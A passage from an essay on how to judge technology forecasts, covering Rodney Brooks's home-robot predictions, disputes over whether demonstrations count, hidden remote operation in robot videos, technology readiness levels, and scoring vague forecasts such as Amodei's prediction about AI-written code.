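Someone deciding whether to fund research can use the date for the demonstration, while someone hoping for help at home can use the date for an affordable product. The forecast also correctly places the demonstration before the product. Brooks also gave separate dates for robots that carry a parcel from a van into a house, with a demonstration no earlier than 2025 and deployment no earlier than 2028.

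He left out several of the seven items. He gave no success rate and no prices for "expensive" or "affordable", and he judges the results himself. He also left out much of the work between a demonstration and a product. A reader of his essay on time scales suggested distinguishing between a successful demonstration, repeatable operation on the intended task, and use at other sites. It would be useful to add repeatable operation to the home-robot forecast, because a robot could work perfectly in one laboratory kitchen and get stuck in another.

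#### The dispute over four-legged robots

Brooks's prediction about the demonstration would be correct if nobody showed such a robot before 2026. In his January 2026 review, Brooks wrote that nobody had. He didn't count small four-legged robots because they move their legs too fast to be safe around children and can't do anything useful.

In calvinfo's Hacker News discussion *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a reader called bhelkey accused Brooks of adding two conditions to the 2018 prediction to make himself right. The prediction hadn't required the robot to be safe around children or to do anything useful. Another reader replied that these robots charge through clutter instead of navigating around it, and asked whether a 1990s radio-controlled car with its trigger taped down would count too. bhelkey said that would be a fair objection, but it wasn't the one Brooks had made. A third reader thought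 Brooks had obviously meant a useful robot for an ordinary family home.

bhelkey is right about the wording. A laboratory demonstration doesn't have to be safe for children, since the laboratory can keep them out. But Brooks had better reasons available in the same review. He noted that four-legged robots are wider than people, still slip and can't open unfamiliar doors. The first of these bears directly on the narrow gaps in his prediction. Nobody in the discussion named a demonstration that covered anything close to "just about any" home, either. His verdict was therefore probably correct, though not for the reasons he gave.

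A judge could have avoided the argument with a rule such as "The robot must reach a chosen room in at least 45 of 50 occupied homes that it has never entered before, without damaging anything or receiving human help." Any robot that passed would count, regardless of how many legs it had.

#### Remote control in home-robot demonstrations

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks writes that there was still no such demonstration by mid-2026. His standard is strict, since he considers a demonstration solid only if it "works again and again". He describes the "homes" in videos of humanoid robots as film sets, with wide, clear walkways and no people. He also thinks his predicted dates for products may prove too early.

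Hidden human help is a more serious problem in judging these videos. In his January review, Brooks claimed that companies show videos of robots handling objects by themselves, but that a person controls the robot remotely in every in-person demonstration. He also said that all the companies' current plans for robots in customers' homes involve a remote operator. Brooks has spent decades building robots, but he co-founded a company that sells a different kind, and he doesn't name the demonstrations he means.

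One well-known case supports part of Brooks's claim. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, a Wall Street Journal reporter watched the robot do chores while an employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. 1X was open about this. But the case involves one robot before its planned deliveries in 2026, so it doesn't prove his claim about every company's 2026 demonstrations.

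A video can't establish that a robot is working alone, because a person may be operating it from another building. Cutting the robot's internet connection would rule out a distant operator, but it would also stop a robot that runs its AI model on a remote computer. An independent observer should therefore be able to inspect the control records, as well as choose the home and the tasks on the day. If the company refuses, a forecaster can still count the video as a selected demonstration of what the robot's body can do, but not as evidence that it can work alone.

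### Rating readiness and breadth together

Engineers use a more detailed scale, NASA's technology readiness levels, to describe the stages between an idea and a working product. The levels run from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 4 the technology works in a laboratory, at level 7 a prototype works in its intended environment, and at level 9 the system has worked successfully in actual operation.

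In *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels*, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2021) applied the scale to AI. A single level for "speech recognition" or "household robots" would be misleading, because a narrow version can be on sale while a broader one barely works in a laboratory. They therefore plotted readiness against generality, the range of tasks or conditions a technology covers, so one technology can have several levels. In their examples, readiness was high for narrow versions and much lower for general ones.

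Brooks's evidence about home robots fits this pattern. The levels below are rough estimates based on it.

| What the robot does | Evidence | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans floors | A company Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes | 9 |
| Finds its way around one storey | Products from Amazon and Matic navigate well but can't handle steps | 8 or 9 |
| Gets around just about any home | No laboratory demonstration by mid-2026, according to Brooks | 3 or lower |

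A forecaster who wrote only "home robots will reach level 9" could claim success by pointing to a robot vacuum cleaner. Stating the breadth as well prevents this and shows where progress has stopped, with steps the main obstacle in this case.

Readiness levels work best as a quick description of where a technology stands, and a forecaster can then write the exact question for the next level. They don't replace the seven items, because a system can reach level 9 without being very good. Babel Fish, for example, was in operation in 1997 but translated badly. The levels also don't specify a price or how much human help is acceptable.

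### Judging old, vague forecasts

Nobody can add a threshold to a forecast from 2012 without changing what the forecaster said. The fairest approach is to report a verdict under each plausible reading, as follows:

1. List the readings that the forecaster's words and their context support.
2. Remove any reading under which the forecast had already come true when the forecaster made it. By 2018, for example, cars had driven themselves in many demonstrations, so a prediction that they would do so again deserves no credit.
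3. Give a verdict for each remaining reading.
4. Say which reading fits best, and decide this before looking at the verdicts if possible.

The table applies this to Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" by 10 September 2025, using the estimates available that autumn.

| Reading of "the code" | Support for this reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code in the world | Strong: he was answering a question about jobs and named no company | False |
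| All merged code at Anthropic | Weak: he didn't limit the forecast to Anthropic | False: about 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts for one use | Weak, for the same reason | Uncertain: probably closer to 90% than to 50% |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | Very weak: this would leave out most of the company | True |

Amodei's prediction was wrong on the most natural reading and right only on one that few listeners would have had in mind, so calling it true would be misleading. But a simple verdict of "false" would hide how quickly some teams had changed.

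#### Whether this lets everyone claim success

One objection is that a forecaster could quote the one favourable verdict and ignore the rest. Brooks had a similar worry in an earlier review, where he refused to let people blame Covid for missed dates. If they could, he argued, they could also blame an unexpectedly hard engineering problem or customers who didn't like the product. He thinks forecasters should have allowed for such surprises.

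That is a good argument against accepting excuses, but allowing several readings of a forecast doesn't have to mean accepting excuses. A forecaster who makes an excuse asks people to overlook that the predicted event didn't happen, while a reading is an interpretation of which event was predicted. The forecast's original wording limits the possible readings. Audi's promise of "full autonomy" in 2017, for example, is false on every reasonable reading.

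A forecast deserves full credit if it is true under every plausible reading, and very little if it is true only under the loosest. Anyone comparing forecasters should use the same threshold for all of them. Otherwise an optimist about driverless cars can count a demonstration, a sceptic can require general reliable use, and both can claim to have been right.

For a personal track record, it's reasonable to settle doubtful cases against the forecaster, who could have been clearer. Brundage did this when he marked his own StarCraft forecast false. This rule would be a poor one for studying whether experts as a group are too optimistic, because it would make them all look worse than they were. A researcher studying that question should report scores under both the loosest and the strictest plausible readings of the forecasts.

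Brooks followed the stricter rule himself in 2026. He had predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 major US cities before 2028. He says he meant cars that were "really driverless", but he decided to count services like Waymo's too. This makes the prediction easier to prove wrong, though he still expects it to come true.
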